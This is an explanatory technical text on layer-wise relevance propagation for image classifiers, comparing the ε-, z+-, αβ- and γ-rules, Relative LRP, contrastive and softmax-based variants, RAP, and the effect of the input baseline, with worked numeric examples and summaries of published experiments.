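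The αβ-rule can amplify relevance even in an ordinary ReLU network. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes 2 to its positive contributions and −1 to its negative ones, however small they are. A contribution of −0.01 receives the full −1 if it is the only negative one. The sum of the absolute relevances can therefore triple at each layer. In Gibaru and Nyiri's runs on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a version of this rule produced relevances whose absolute values added up to 21 times the logit in the median photograph. The z+-rule doesn't amplify relevance this way, because the positive contributions to an active ReLU neuron never add up to less than its output.

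### What the ε-rule changes

The ε-rule makes every denominator a little larger in absolute size:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

where z_j is the total of neuron j, including its bias. With ε = 0.1, the neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.9 and a relevance of 1 passes on 5/0.2 = 25 and −4.9/0.2 = −24.5. These add up to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. Unlike the share that goes to a bias, this half does not go to any part of the network.

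The sign in the formula matters if totals can be negative. Nyiri and Gibaru always add a positive ε, so a total of −0.1 and an ε of 0.1 would give a denominator of zero. The two versions agree for an active ReLU neuron if its total includes the bias, because that total is always positive.

In a ReLU network, the ε-rule amounts to gradient×input with an extra factor of z_j/(z_j + ε) at every active neuron. With ε = 0.1, a neuron with an output of 0.1 passes on half its relevance, and one with an output of 10 passes on 99%. The rule therefore reduces the influence of weakly active neurons, but it shrinks a neuron's positive and negative contributions by the same factor. On the grainy wall, where each active neuron has an output of 1, an ε of 0.1 changes the relevance values from −10 and 11 to about −8.8 and 9.7, so the speckle is hardly weaker.

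So ε removes noise if the noise comes mainly through weakly active neurons and the evidence through strongly active ones. If it is the other way round, ε can remove the evidence instead. Suppose a hundred neurons respond to a cat's fur with an output of 0.1 each, one neuron responds to the road with an output of 5, and the logit is the sum of these outputs, 15. Under LRP-0, the fur neurons have a total relevance of 10 and the road neuron has 5. With ε = 1, the fur neurons pass on about 0.9 in total, while the road neuron passes on about 4.2 (the division at the logit itself lowers both by another 6%). The map now mostly marks the road instead of the cat, although the network is the same.

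The effect of a given ε depends on the size of the activations. A value of 0.1 hardly matters in a layer where typical outputs are around 50, but it removes most of the relevance in a layer where outputs are around 0.02. The losses also compound across layers. If each of ten layers passes on 90% of its relevance, only about 35% reaches the pixels.

It helps to make the map with several values of ε and compare the relevance of each region. If the cat loses its relevance as ε increases while the road keeps its own, the cat's relevance came through weakly active neurons. Only replacing the cat's pixels can show whether those neurons matter to the logit. A clean map alone is a poor reason to choose a large ε, because a large enough value makes almost any map look sparse.

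Arras and colleagues note that the ε-rule works well for language models but that other rules have proved more suitable for the convolutional layers of image classifiers. They compute LRP as a modified gradient×input by changing a few of the network's non-linear layers so that automatic differentiation returns the relevance. For AttnLRP, a variant of LRP for language models, this was about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an existing program that calculates the relevance explicitly at each layer. Computing LRP this way cannot by itself remove irregularities that come from the derivatives.

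### Jumps when a ReLU switches on

LRP-0 maps can also change abruptly when the image barely changes. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 5 and −5.001. Their sum is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and the neuron passes on no relevance. If a tiny change in one pixel turns the second contribution into −4.999, the neuron outputs 0.001 and passes on relevance of 5g and −4.999g. The logit has changed by only 0.001g, but the neuron's two inputs have gained large relevance of opposite sign.

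Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the size of such a jump depends on the contributions that cancel at the neuron, however small the change in the image. The jumps of all the inputs, including the biases, add up to zero. Between switches, the derivatives stay constant, and each pixel's relevance changes only in proportion to the pixel's value.

The ε-rule does help here. With ε = 0.1, the newly active neuron passes on only about 1% of what it would under LRP-0, roughly 0.05g and −0.05g, and the amount grows gradually as the neuron becomes more active. But if ε is one millionth, the amount grows so steeply that it is practically a jump.

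The z+-rule has no jump at a ReLU either. The neuron's relevance shrinks to zero along with its output, and the rule divides this relevance by the sum of the positive contributions, which stays near 5.

The αβ-rule is usually continuous at a ReLU too, except when a newly active neuron makes the first negative contribution to a neuron above it. The newly active neuron then gets the whole negative share of the relevance at once. In one of Gibaru and Nyiri's small examples, the relevance of two inputs and a bias jumps from 6, 2 and 2 to 22, −16 and 4, while the logit stays at 10.

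Max-pooling can cause jumps in relevance under all these rules. If the two largest inputs in a window are almost equal, a tiny change can swap their order, and all the window's relevance then moves from one to the other. Treating the window as an average in the backward pass avoids this, but the map then no longer equals gradient×input.

To see how much jumps matter in a real network, Gibaru and Nyiri added random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to 40 photographs and ran them through VGG-16. This noise is hundreds of times smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. It changed the logit by a median of 0.000005, but it switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs and changed the largest input in 2,785 pooling windows. They measured how far each map moved by adding up the absolute changes in its values:

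| Rule | Median change in the map |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.5% |
| z+-rule | 0.06% |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 and β = 1 | 0.073% |
| αβ-rule with weights that depend on each neuron's activity | 0.11% |

A change of 1.5% is too small to notice in a plot, but it is 25 times the change in the z+ map, for two images that are practically identical. Gibaru and Nyiri consider the result consistent with their proof. However, the test does not isolate the effect of the ReLUs, because many more pooling windows changed than ReLUs. Neighbouring inputs to a pooling window depend on almost the same pixels, so moving relevance between them may barely affect a z+ map. But under LRP-0, shifting a pattern of alternating signs by one position can reverse the sign of many pixels. Repeating the test with pooling windows treated as averages would show how much of the 1.5% comes from the ReLUs. Repeating it on newer networks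 would also help.

### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru proposed Relative LRP to avoid small denominators without an ε to tune. Their rule multiplies each contribution by the relevance of the neuron above, but divides by the number of that neuron's inputs instead of by their total. Apart from constant factors that depend only on the layer's size and connections, the relevance is

R_i ∝ Σ_j z_ij · R_j

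In a fully connected layer, a neuron with a relevance of 1 and two inputs contributing 5 and −4.9 passes on 2.5 and −2.45. These values no longer explode, but they still have opposite signs. Because the rule never divides by a neuron's output, each route to the logit counts in proportion to the outputs of all the neurons along it. Weakly active neurons therefore have little influence on the map, and the influence of a newly active neuron grows gradually.

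This weighting changes what the map measures. In the three-pixel network, hidden neuron A outputs 2, B outputs 1, and the logit is A minus B. Ignoring constant factors, Relative LRP gives the left, middle and right pixels relevances of 6, −1 and −2. LRP-0 correctly gave the middle pixel zero, but Relative LRP gives it negative relevance because the route through A now counts twice as much as the route through B.

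Nyiri and Gibaru state that their rule satisfies conservation up to a factor that is the same for all inputs. In this example, the values add up to 3 and the logit is 1. If the middle pixel changes from 1 to 1.5, the logit is still 1 but the values add up to 2. The factor therefore varies from image to image, so a common colour scale would not make the maps comparable the way it does under conservation.

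To test the rule, they kept only the inputs with the highest relevance, set the rest to zero, and measured how often the network still classified the image correctly. One network distinguished cats from dogs with 98% accuracy on complete images. With 15% of the inputs left, its accuracy was 81% when the inputs were ranked by Relative LRP and at most 62% when they were ranked by the other rules. Guessing would give about 50%, so the inputs kept under the other rules contained very little useful information.

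They also tested the methods on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with skip connections, using two images from each of 1,000 classes. Relative LRP again did best. The ε-rule did worst on the VGG networks, with an accuracy of about 2.5% when a quarter of the pixels remained. On ResNet-50 it overflowed unless ε was greater than 1, and such a large ε gave bad maps. Nyiri and Gibaru blame repeated division by small values. Gradient×input would have no such divisions in this network, so the cause may be the biases missing from their formula or the fixed sign of ε.

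The black background may also bias the comparison towards maps that follow edges over maps that fill the whole animal, because a few thousand scattered pixels on black can trace the outline of a cat. Nyiri and Gibaru chose to keep relevant pixels because removing them leaves a hole whose shape could influence the network, but the shape of the remaining pixels could influence it too. They compared Relative LRP with single rules at fixed settings, such as γ = 0.25, not with composites that use different rules in different layers.

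They also checked how many of the most relevant pixels fell on the object in images from 12 classes. Relative LRP did well on anemone fish, but no rule did well on ice cream. They suspect that the network relied on things other than the ice cream in those pictures, and treat these results only as a rough guide.

Small denominators can also return in networks with skip connections, where one branch carries a layer's input past several other layers. Relative LRP rescales the relevance of the two branches before adding them, which involves dividing by each branch's total relevance. Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge that this total can be small if positive and negative values cancel. Their later comparison of rules on VGG-16 does not include Relative LRP, so there is no result for it from the same noise test.

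## Positive-only rules and maps that ignore the class

Speckle comes from large contributions of opposite sign, so the z+-rule, the αβ-rule and the γ-rule give the negative ones less weight, or none. Their maps usually have less speckle than those of LRP-0, but they can put positive relevance on background that has no effect on the logit. Over many layers, these rules can also make the maps for "cat" and "dog" almost identical.

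### The rules on one neuron

The z+-rule divides a neuron's relevance among its positive contributions only:

R_i = Σ_j (z⁺_ij / Σ_i′ z⁺_i′j) · R_j

Here z⁺_ij equals the contribution z_ij if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The αβ-rule also divides the relevance among the negative contributions, z⁻_ij, and subtracts a multiple of the result:

R_i = Σ_j (α · z⁺_ij / Σ_i′ z⁺_i′j − β · z⁻_ij / Σ_i′ z⁻_i′j) · R_j

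The condition α − β = 1 keeps the total unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 0, this is the z+-rule.

The γ-rule keeps the single fraction of LRP-0 but multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ. The inputs to a layer that follows a ReLU are never negative, so this amounts to enlarging the positive contributions:

R_i = Σ_j ((z_ij + γ z⁺_ij) / Σ_i′ (z_i′j + γ z⁺_i′j)) · R_j

For the neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.9 and a relevance of 1, LRP-0 passes on 50 and −49. The other three rules work well on this neuron. The γ-rule with γ = 0.25 passes on about 4.6 and −3.6, the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 passes on 2 and −1, and the z+-rule passes on 1 and 0.

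Suppose a neuron receives 3 from the object, and 2 and −2 from two background inputs. Its output and relevance are both 3.

| Rule | Object (+3) | Background (+2) | Background (−2) | Background total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| z+-rule | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 and β = 1 | 3.6 | 2.4 | −3 | −0.6 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 2.65 | 1.76 | −1.41 | 0.35 |

Setting both background inputs to zero leaves the output at 3, so the background as a whole has no effect. LRP-0 assigns it a total relevance of zero, although a plot would show one strongly positive input beside a strongly negative one. The z+-rule assigns it 40% of the relevance and no negative values, so the reader can't see that the two contributions cancel. This is one way a stretch of road can get a smooth red tint.

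The leak grows with the size of the contributions that cancel. If the background inputs contribute 30 and −30, the z+-rule gives the background 30/33, or 91%, of the relevance. The γ-rule with γ = 0.25 gives the object 1 and the background 10 and −8, so the background ends up with two thirds of the total. Relevance can therefore leak even when γ is small. Filters that subtract neighbouring pixels produce large cancelling contributions wherever the picture is bright and nearly uniform.

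The z+-rule also discards evidence against the class. In the three-pixel network from earlier, the logit is hidden neuron A minus hidden neuron B. The rule assigns the whole relevance of 1 to A and then to the left pixel, so the map is 1, 0, 0. The right pixel gets no relevance, even though it lowers the logit by its full value.

Software often offers the z+-rule under other names. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation both use it. Deep Taylor decomposition derives the rule by expanding each neuron's relevance around an input at which the neuron is just inactive. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, object that this derivation assumes every neuron's relevance equals its activation, which holds only at the top of the network. The derivation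 therefore gives little reason to trust a z+ map over a check on the image itself.

### How the class disappears from the map

For a given image, each rule defines a matrix of fractions for each layer. The entry for input i and neuron j is the fraction of j's relevance that goes to i. LRP multiplies the relevance by these matrices in turn, from the output layer back to the pixels. The fractions depend on the image and the weights but not on which class the map explains, so the class affects the map only through the starting relevance at the output.

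Under the z+-rule, no neuron passes down a negative fraction of its relevance. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. The matrix is then (0.6, 0.4; 0.4, 0.6). Let one class start with all its relevance on the left neuron, (1, 0), and another with all its relevance on the right, (0, 1).

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Difference per neuron |
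|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.04 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.008 |

Each layer mixes the two neurons' relevance and shrinks the difference between them to a fifth. After ten layers, the difference is about one ten-millionth of its original size, so both classes have practically the same map.

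With negative fractions, the difference between the two classes can persist or even grow. If a neuron's contributions are 3 and −1, LRP-0 passes on 1.5 and −0.5 times its relevance. In a network of such layers, with the larger share always going straight down, the difference would be 2, then 4, then 8. The negative values that make LRP-0 maps noisy therefore also keep the maps for the two classes different. If all contributions were positive, LRP-0 would behave exactly like the z+-rule.

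Sixt and colleagues prove in general that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same column, as the number of matrices grows. Such a matrix turns any starting relevance into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class can then change only the map's scale or sign, and scaling the map for display removes the difference in scale.

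The theorem requires the matrices to have bounded size and their entries to converge to a limit. No column of that limit may be zero, and no two columns may be orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when the two neurons share no inputs. If each neuron in the example passed all its relevance to the neuron directly below it, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would never mix, however many layers followed.

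Real networks have finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with layer sizes like those of VGG-16. For non-negative matrices, the remaining difference shrank exponentially and reached the level of rounding error after seven multiplications. Setting half the entries to zero slowed this only slightly.

In convolutional layers, relevance converges in a more limited way. At each position in the image, such a layer has many neurons, one for each feature map. A filter that covers a single position mixes only the neurons at that position, so relevance converges within each position but doesn't move between positions. If the upper layers assign more relevance to the left side for "zebra" and to the right side for "elephant", that coarse difference survives, but the fine pattern within each side becomes the same for both classes.

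Filters that cover 3 by 3 positions overlap, so relevance can spread sideways, though more slowly than in a fully connected layer. The feature maps in the last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 have only 7 by 7 positions, so a few such filters in succession cover most of the map, and relevance gradually loses even its coarse position.

### How far real maps converge

Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence by putting random relevance at the top of a network instead of a class's logit. They passed two such vectors down through the network for the same image and compared them at every layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They used 200 images, with five random vectors each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers.

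| Rule | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | No convergence | No convergence |
| z+-rule | At least 0.99 | At least 0.99 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 and β = 1 | At least 0.99 | At least 0.99 |
| αβ-rule, α = 5 and β = 4 | Weaker convergence, noisy maps | Considerable convergence |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, z+ or αβ in convolutional ones | Coarse position still depends on the class | Convergence across the whole image |

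The z+-rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even on the small network. In convolutional layers, however, similarity was measured separately at each position, so a value near 1 doesn't by itself prove that two whole maps look alike.

Sixt and colleagues compared a complete map for the correct class with one for a random class, scoring their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps from the rules that converge scored very close to 1, and those from the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, VGG-16's z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked identical. Sixt and colleagues also randomised the weights of the upper layers, but other researchers dispute what this test shows.

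The αβ-rule produces negative relevance, but a few negative entries aren't always enough to stop the convergence. On VGG-16, the stronger setting preserved more of the class, but its maps had more of the noise that the rule should remove. Sixt and colleagues did not test the γ-rule. As γ grows, its matrices move from those of LRP-0 towards those of the z+-rule, so its maps should lose the class. Localisation tests on VGG-16 can measure how quickly this happens.

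Sixt and colleagues' test of DeepLIFT supports the explanation. DeepLIFT resembles LRP but measures each contribution against a reference input, and it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other in every layer. It did not converge until the researchers kept the two kinds of relevance separate.

The composite in the last row of the table, which uses LRP-0 at the top, is a common choice. It keeps some class information in VGG-16 because the fully connected layers can send different amounts of relevance to different positions. ResNet-50 instead averages each feature map over the whole grid before its single fully connected layer, so every position starts with the same derivatives. The convolutional layers then remove most of what distinguishes the classes.

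These networks are old, but the theorem depends on the signs of the fractions and the number of layers, not on when a network was designed. Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the problem. People can easily blame an odd map on the network, and the usual test photographs contain only one object, so a map that marks the most prominent object looks right for the correct class. Losing the class information may do little harm in some applications, and they mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features are informative and nothing in the image points to a competing class.

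The easiest way to check a suspicious map is to make a second one for an unrelated class and scale both to the same total relevance. If a road in the image has the same relevance for "cat" and for "toaster", its relevance in the "cat" map is no evidence that it supports "cat" in particular. Related classes don't suit this test, because the scores for two breeds of cat may really depend on the same pixels.

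### Subtracting the other classes

Gu and colleagues noticed that maps for different classes were nearly identical before Sixt and colleagues explained why. They ran LRP on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, with the z+-rule in every layer but the first. The maps for the three most likely classes were almost the same, and so was a map for ten randomly chosen classes together.

Even individual neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 had nearly identical maps. A neuron in that layer usually receives positive contributions from all over the image, and the z+-rule spreads the neuron's relevance over all of them. Information about coarse position can therefore disappear before the relevance reaches the convolutional layers.

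Their explanation was that the same ReLUs are active and the same inputs win in each pooling window, whichever class the map explains. That determines which neurons can receive relevance but not how much each one gets. LRP-0 uses the same active neurons and pooling choices, yet its maps differ between classes. Sixt and colleagues also reject the explanation.

As a remedy, Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts a map for everything except the target class:

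R_contrast = max(0, R_target − R_other)

In one version, R_other starts from all the other classes, which share the target's logit equally. With 1,000 classes and a logit of 10, the target starts with 10 and each other class with about −0.01. The other version keeps the target class but reverses the sign of its weights in the last layer, so R_other starts from the neurons that lower that class's logit.

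In photographs with a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary maps of VGG-16 marked both animals for both classes. Both contrastive versions marked only the zebra for "zebra" and only the elephant for "African elephant", even in pictures of mixed herds. Gu and colleagues add that, in their examples, the contrastive maps always differed between classes but did not always mark something meaningful.

They also replaced a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around the most relevant point with the dataset's average colours and measured how far the output for the correct class fell:

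| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP with the z+-rule | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The gain on VGG-16 is small, and guided backpropagation did even better. Guided backpropagation passes back only positive derivatives, and Sixt and colleagues found that its maps hardly depend on the upper layers. Its success shows that the test is a poor measure of whether a method separates classes. In most of these photographs the most prominent object is also the correct answer, so a map can do well without depending on the class. The zebra pictures are better evidence, but there are only a few.

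Subtracting one class's map from another's doesn't stop the maps from converging either. In the two-neuron example, the maps after three layers differ by only 0.008 and −0.008, but scaling the difference for display turns these values into 1 and −1, which makes it look strong. Sixt and colleagues found the same in the cat and dog photograph, where the contrastive map was essentially the tiny difference between two nearly equal maps. That difference may still highlight the right animal, but its values no longer measure how much either animal contributed to the logit. Showing the original maps and their difference on a common scale reveals how small the difference is.

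### Logit or softmax

The equal treatment of the other classes is the main complaint of Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. An elephant beside the zebra competes with it directly, while a toaster that isn't in the picture doesn't. They therefore start from the derivative of the target's probability with respect to each logit. The softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, gives

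R_t = p_t (1 − p_t) for the target class t
R_n = −p_t p_n for every other class n

where p is the probability that the network assigns to a class. If "zebra" has a probability of 0.6 and "elephant" 0.3, the zebra starts with 0.24 and the elephant with −0.18, and the remaining classes share −0.06. The elephant thus accounts for three quarters of the subtraction, compared with about a thousandth in contrastive LRP. Both methods discard negative values at the end.

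On the same kind of zebra pictures, Iwana and colleagues found that their maps separated the animals more cleanly than contrastive LRP and had less background noise. Their most telling test used the second most likely class in each of 50,000 photographs. They replaced a small patch at the point the map marked as most relevant to that class, then measured the class's probability. Replacing the patch chosen by their method lowered the probability most at every patch size, while replacing the one chosen by ordinary LRP raised it. That patch was presumably on the main object, so removing it made the second class more likely. This is direct evidence that a z+ map can mark pixels that count against the class it is meant to explain.

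The method failed when the object filled the picture or was a minor part of it, as with the chocolate sauce in one photograph. Iwana and colleagues attribute the failure on minor objects to other classes overwhelming the target.

They also describe a small network in which the equal penalties of contrastive LRP erase the true cause of a decision. A similar case shows that the softmax version doesn't always prevent this. Suppose the target's logit is 10, with 8 from neuron 1 and 2 from neuron 2. Two other classes each have a logit of 1, with 0.8 from neuron 1 and 0.2 from neuron 3. Neuron 1 supplies 7.2 of the target's 9-point lead over each other class.

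Contrastive LRP starts with a relevance of 10 for the target class and −5 for each of the other two. Neuron 1 receives 8 − 4 − 4 = 0, and only neuron 2 keeps positive relevance. The softmax version starts with the same proportions because the other two classes are equally likely, so it also gives neuron 1 zero relevance. In both methods, the other classes together start with as much negative relevance as the target has positive relevance, although their logits are much smaller.

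Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, criticise this use of the softmax derivative as insufficiently justified and propose to subtract complete maps instead:

R_weighted = R_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s R_s

Here R_s is the map for class s, started from that class's logit, and α_s is the class's probability divided by the total probability of all classes except the target. This α is unrelated to the one in the αβ-rule. In the example, α is 0.5 for each of the other classes. Neuron 1 gets 8 − 0.5 · 0.8 − 0.5 · 0.8 = 7.2, neuron 2 gets 2, and neuron 3 gets −0.5 · 0.2 − 0.5 · 0.2 = −0.2. These values add up to the lead of 9.

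For gradient-based maps, including LRP-0 in a ReLU network, Wang and Wang's subtraction gives the same map as starting from the probability, except for a factor of p_t(1 − p_t). That factor is nearly zero when the network is very confident, which makes the map faint and prone to rounding errors. Starting from the log-odds of the class avoids this, because their derivative is 1 for the target's logit and −α_s for each other logit s. In LRP-0, this means each logit starts with its own value times that derivative, here 10, −0.5 and −0.5.

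Wang and Wang's argument for subtracting applies directly to irrelevant background. Suppose a background pixel has the value 1, and a linear classifier's weight for that pixel increases by 5 for every class. All logits rise by 5 and the probabilities stay the same, but the pixel's relevance in every single-class map also rises by 5. Each map is faithful to its logit, but the added relevance has no bearing on the decision.

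In one example with two similar seabirds, a network given an image of a black-footed albatross assigned a probability of 0.221 to "albatross" and 0.731 to "northern fulmar". GradCAM makes coarse maps from a late convolutional layer. Blurring the pixels with negative values in its map for "albatross" should have raised the probability of that class, but the probability fell below 0.05, because the ordinary map had kept features that supported the fulmar even more than the albatross. With the weighted map, it rose to 0.835.

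Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the original paper's main experiments. They tested nine networks by changing the pixels slightly in the direction of each map. The ordinary maps mainly raised the logit, while the weighted ones raised the probability and the accuracy. The researchers had to correct an equation in the original paper, and their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, but their measurements agreed with the original ones.

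They did not test LRP down to the pixels. The closest result uses the activation times the derivative in a late convolutional layer, which Wang and Wang equate with LRP stopped at that layer. Eriksson and colleagues chose bird photographs with two plausible classes and compared only the probabilities of those two. The runner-up class started with a probability of 0.288. Blurring everything outside its positive regions raised this to 0.560 with the ordinary map and 0.738 with the weighted map.

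Eriksson and colleagues also found that subtracting the plain average of the other classes' maps hardly changed a GradCAM map. Contrastive LRP succeeds with much the same subtraction, probably because z+ maps share a large positive pattern that remains after averaging over 999 classes, whereas signed maps for unrelated classes mostly cancel each other, leaving little to subtract. In one of Eriksson and colleagues' weighted maps, a few background spots stood out for the top class, and they suspect that the network used those spots.

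Even a correct subtraction can hide background that the network uses. Suppose a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant on grass, and the exact contributions are these:

| Region | "Zebra" logit | "Elephant" logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Elephant | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Grass | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The difference map leaves the grass blank, although replacing the grass would lower both logits by 4. This is correct for explaining the choice between the two animals, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the network will recognise a zebra in a zoo. If the method also discards negative values, the elephant disappears too, and the map no longer shows why the decision was close.

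The same thing can happen with objects that often appear together. In one of Iwana and colleagues' examples, the map for "spider web" leaves out almost all of the spider. The network may well use spiders to recognise webs, but if a spider raises the logit for "spider" more, subtraction removes the spider from the map. A map from the logit is therefore the better starting point for finding out whether the network uses a region. A map from the log-odds is the better starting point for finding out whether the region favours one class over another, and making both maps takes little extra time.

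### Ranking by size instead of sign

In *Relative Attributing Propagation*, Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) point out that the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 often gives the same part of an object both large positive and large negative relevance, which then cancel or leave a mixture of red and blue. Their method, RAP, ranks neurons by the size of their contributions instead of the sign.

At the last layer, the method replaces each contribution to the logit with its absolute value, then rescales these values to keep the total unchanged. In every layer below except the first, it divides each neuron's relevance among the inputs that contribute positively, as the z+-rule does. It also gives positive relevance to the inputs that contribute negatively, equal in total to the neuron's relevance times the negative contributions' share of all contributions by absolute size. This raises the total, so the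 method subtracts the excess equally from all active inputs.

For the neuron with contributions of 3, 2 and −2, the positive contributions receive 1.8 and 1.2. The negative one makes up 2/7 of the absolute total, so it receives 2/7 × 3, or about 0.86. The total is then 0.86 more than the neuron's relevance of 3, and subtracting a third of this excess from each input leaves 1.51, 0.91 and 0.57. The two background inputs, which cancel each other out, hold about half of the relevance, more than under the z+-rule.

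RAP also changes the meaning of negative relevance, so blue in its maps marks what contributes little rather than what counts against the class. If the neuron has a fourth input that contributes 0.1, that input receives a relevance of about −0.15, although it supports the neuron's output. The input that contributes −2 still receives positive relevance.

This makes RAP a poor choice for separating two objects. Suppose the logit for "zebra" is 1, with 4 from a neuron that responds to the zebra and −3 from one that responds to the elephant. RAP's first step gives these neurons 4/7 and 3/7, so the elephant gets three quarters as much positive relevance as the zebra. RAP does not subtract one class from another, and taking absolute values hides the fact that the elephant neuron lowered the zebra logit.

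Nam and colleagues mostly measured how well the maps covered objects. They divided the average positive relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it, so lower values are better. They also turned the maps into outlines and scored their overlap with hand-drawn ones, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Measure | RAP | z+-rule | αβ-rule, α = 2 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-to-inside ratio, VGG-16 | 0.341 | 0.474 | 0.524 |
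| Outside-to-inside ratio, ResNet-50 | 0.166 | 0.429 | 0.299 |
| Overlap on ImageNet, VGG-16 | 62.2 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| Overlap on PASCAL VOC, VGG-16 | 55.6 | 49.8 | 46.9 |

RAP's overlap on ImageNet was close to that of systems trained to outline objects. It is good at finding the main object, but a method can do that without showing why the network chose one class over another. If a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag, a map that outlined the horse would score well but would not show that the classifier relied on the tag.

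Nam and colleagues also set the pixels with the lowest relevance to zero, 100 at a time and up to 4,000 per image. Accuracy hardly changed with RAP but fell quickly with the other methods that assign negative relevance. This fits the fact that negative relevance means different things in different methods. The most negative pixels in an LRP-0 map can strongly influence the logit, and they often lie on the object next to the most positive ones.

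## The first layer and the choice of baseline

Zero is a natural baseline for hidden layers because a ReLU neuron with an output of zero passes nothing on. Pixels have no such baseline, since 0 can mean black, white or mid-grey depending on how a program prepares its images. This choice can determine whether a plain background receives relevance.

### Which colour is zero

Under LRP-0, a pixel's contribution to a neuron is how much the neuron's total changes when the pixel goes from zero to its actual value. Zero is therefore the baseline, the input value that counts as no evidence.

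Most image classifiers receive normalized brightness values. The program subtracts the dataset's mean from each raw value and divides by the dataset's standard deviation. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.225, a black pixel becomes (0 − 0.45)/0.225 = −2. With a weight of −0.5, it contributes +1.

The same neuron can take raw pixel values if we include the normalisation in its weight and bias. The weight becomes −0.5/0.225 = −2.22 and the bias rises by 1. The neuron's output is the same for every image, but the +1 now comes from the bias, and the black pixel contributes 0.

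| Pixel | Brightness | Contribution, normalised input | Contribution, raw input | Added bias, raw input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average grey | 0.45 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| White | 1 | −1.22 | −2.22 | +1 |

Only the subtraction affects the contributions, because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks each value and increases its weight by the same factor.

In a network with normalised input, the black border of a photograph can hold strong relevance while a road of average grey has almost none. With raw input, the road can hold strong relevance while the border has almost none. Neither map shows whether the network uses the border or the road.

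The same trick lets a user choose the baseline. To measure pixels against a colour c, the user subtracts c from the input and adds the sum of each filter's weights times c to its bias. LRP-0 equals gradient×input in a ReLU network, so each pixel's relevance is then its derivative times its difference from c. If the relevance on a road disappears when c is the grey of the road, it came from the difference between the road's colour and the old baseline. If the first layer pads the image with zeros, the padding must change to −c to keep the output the same.

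### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues devised a test for this dependence. They trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. Both networks had the same weights, derivatives and accuracy (98.3%). They argue that a reliable method should produce the same map for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance.

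Maps of the plain derivatives passed the test, but LRP with a zero baseline failed because it gives no relevance to pixels with the value 0. In the first network, the black background has the value 0 and receives none. In the second, the background has the value −1 and can receive relevance, while the white centre of each stroke has the value 0 and can't.

They also tested integrated gradients, which averages the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline image to the actual image and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. The method passed with a black image as the baseline, because the value for black shifted along with the data. They then replaced the uniform shift with a checkerboard, which shifted different pixels by different amounts.

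| Method | Map after uniform shift | Map after checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | Changes | Changes |
| LRP with a zero baseline | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same | Changes |
| PatternAttribution, baseline estimated from data | Same | Same |

In the last experiment, they computed a shift that would make gradient×input reproduce a hand-drawn cat. They did this by dividing the drawing by the derivatives for one digit and subtracting the digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible, and the cat still appeared in every map except PatternAttribution's.

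One can answer that both LRP maps divide the logit correctly, one relative to a black baseline and the other relative to a white one. The black baseline failed on the checkerboard only because it stayed uniform while the data shifted by different amounts at different pixels. If the baseline had shifted with each pixel, integrated gradients would have passed. This answer justifies the arithmetic but not the usual practice, in which users don't choose the baseline and may not know which one the preprocessing set.

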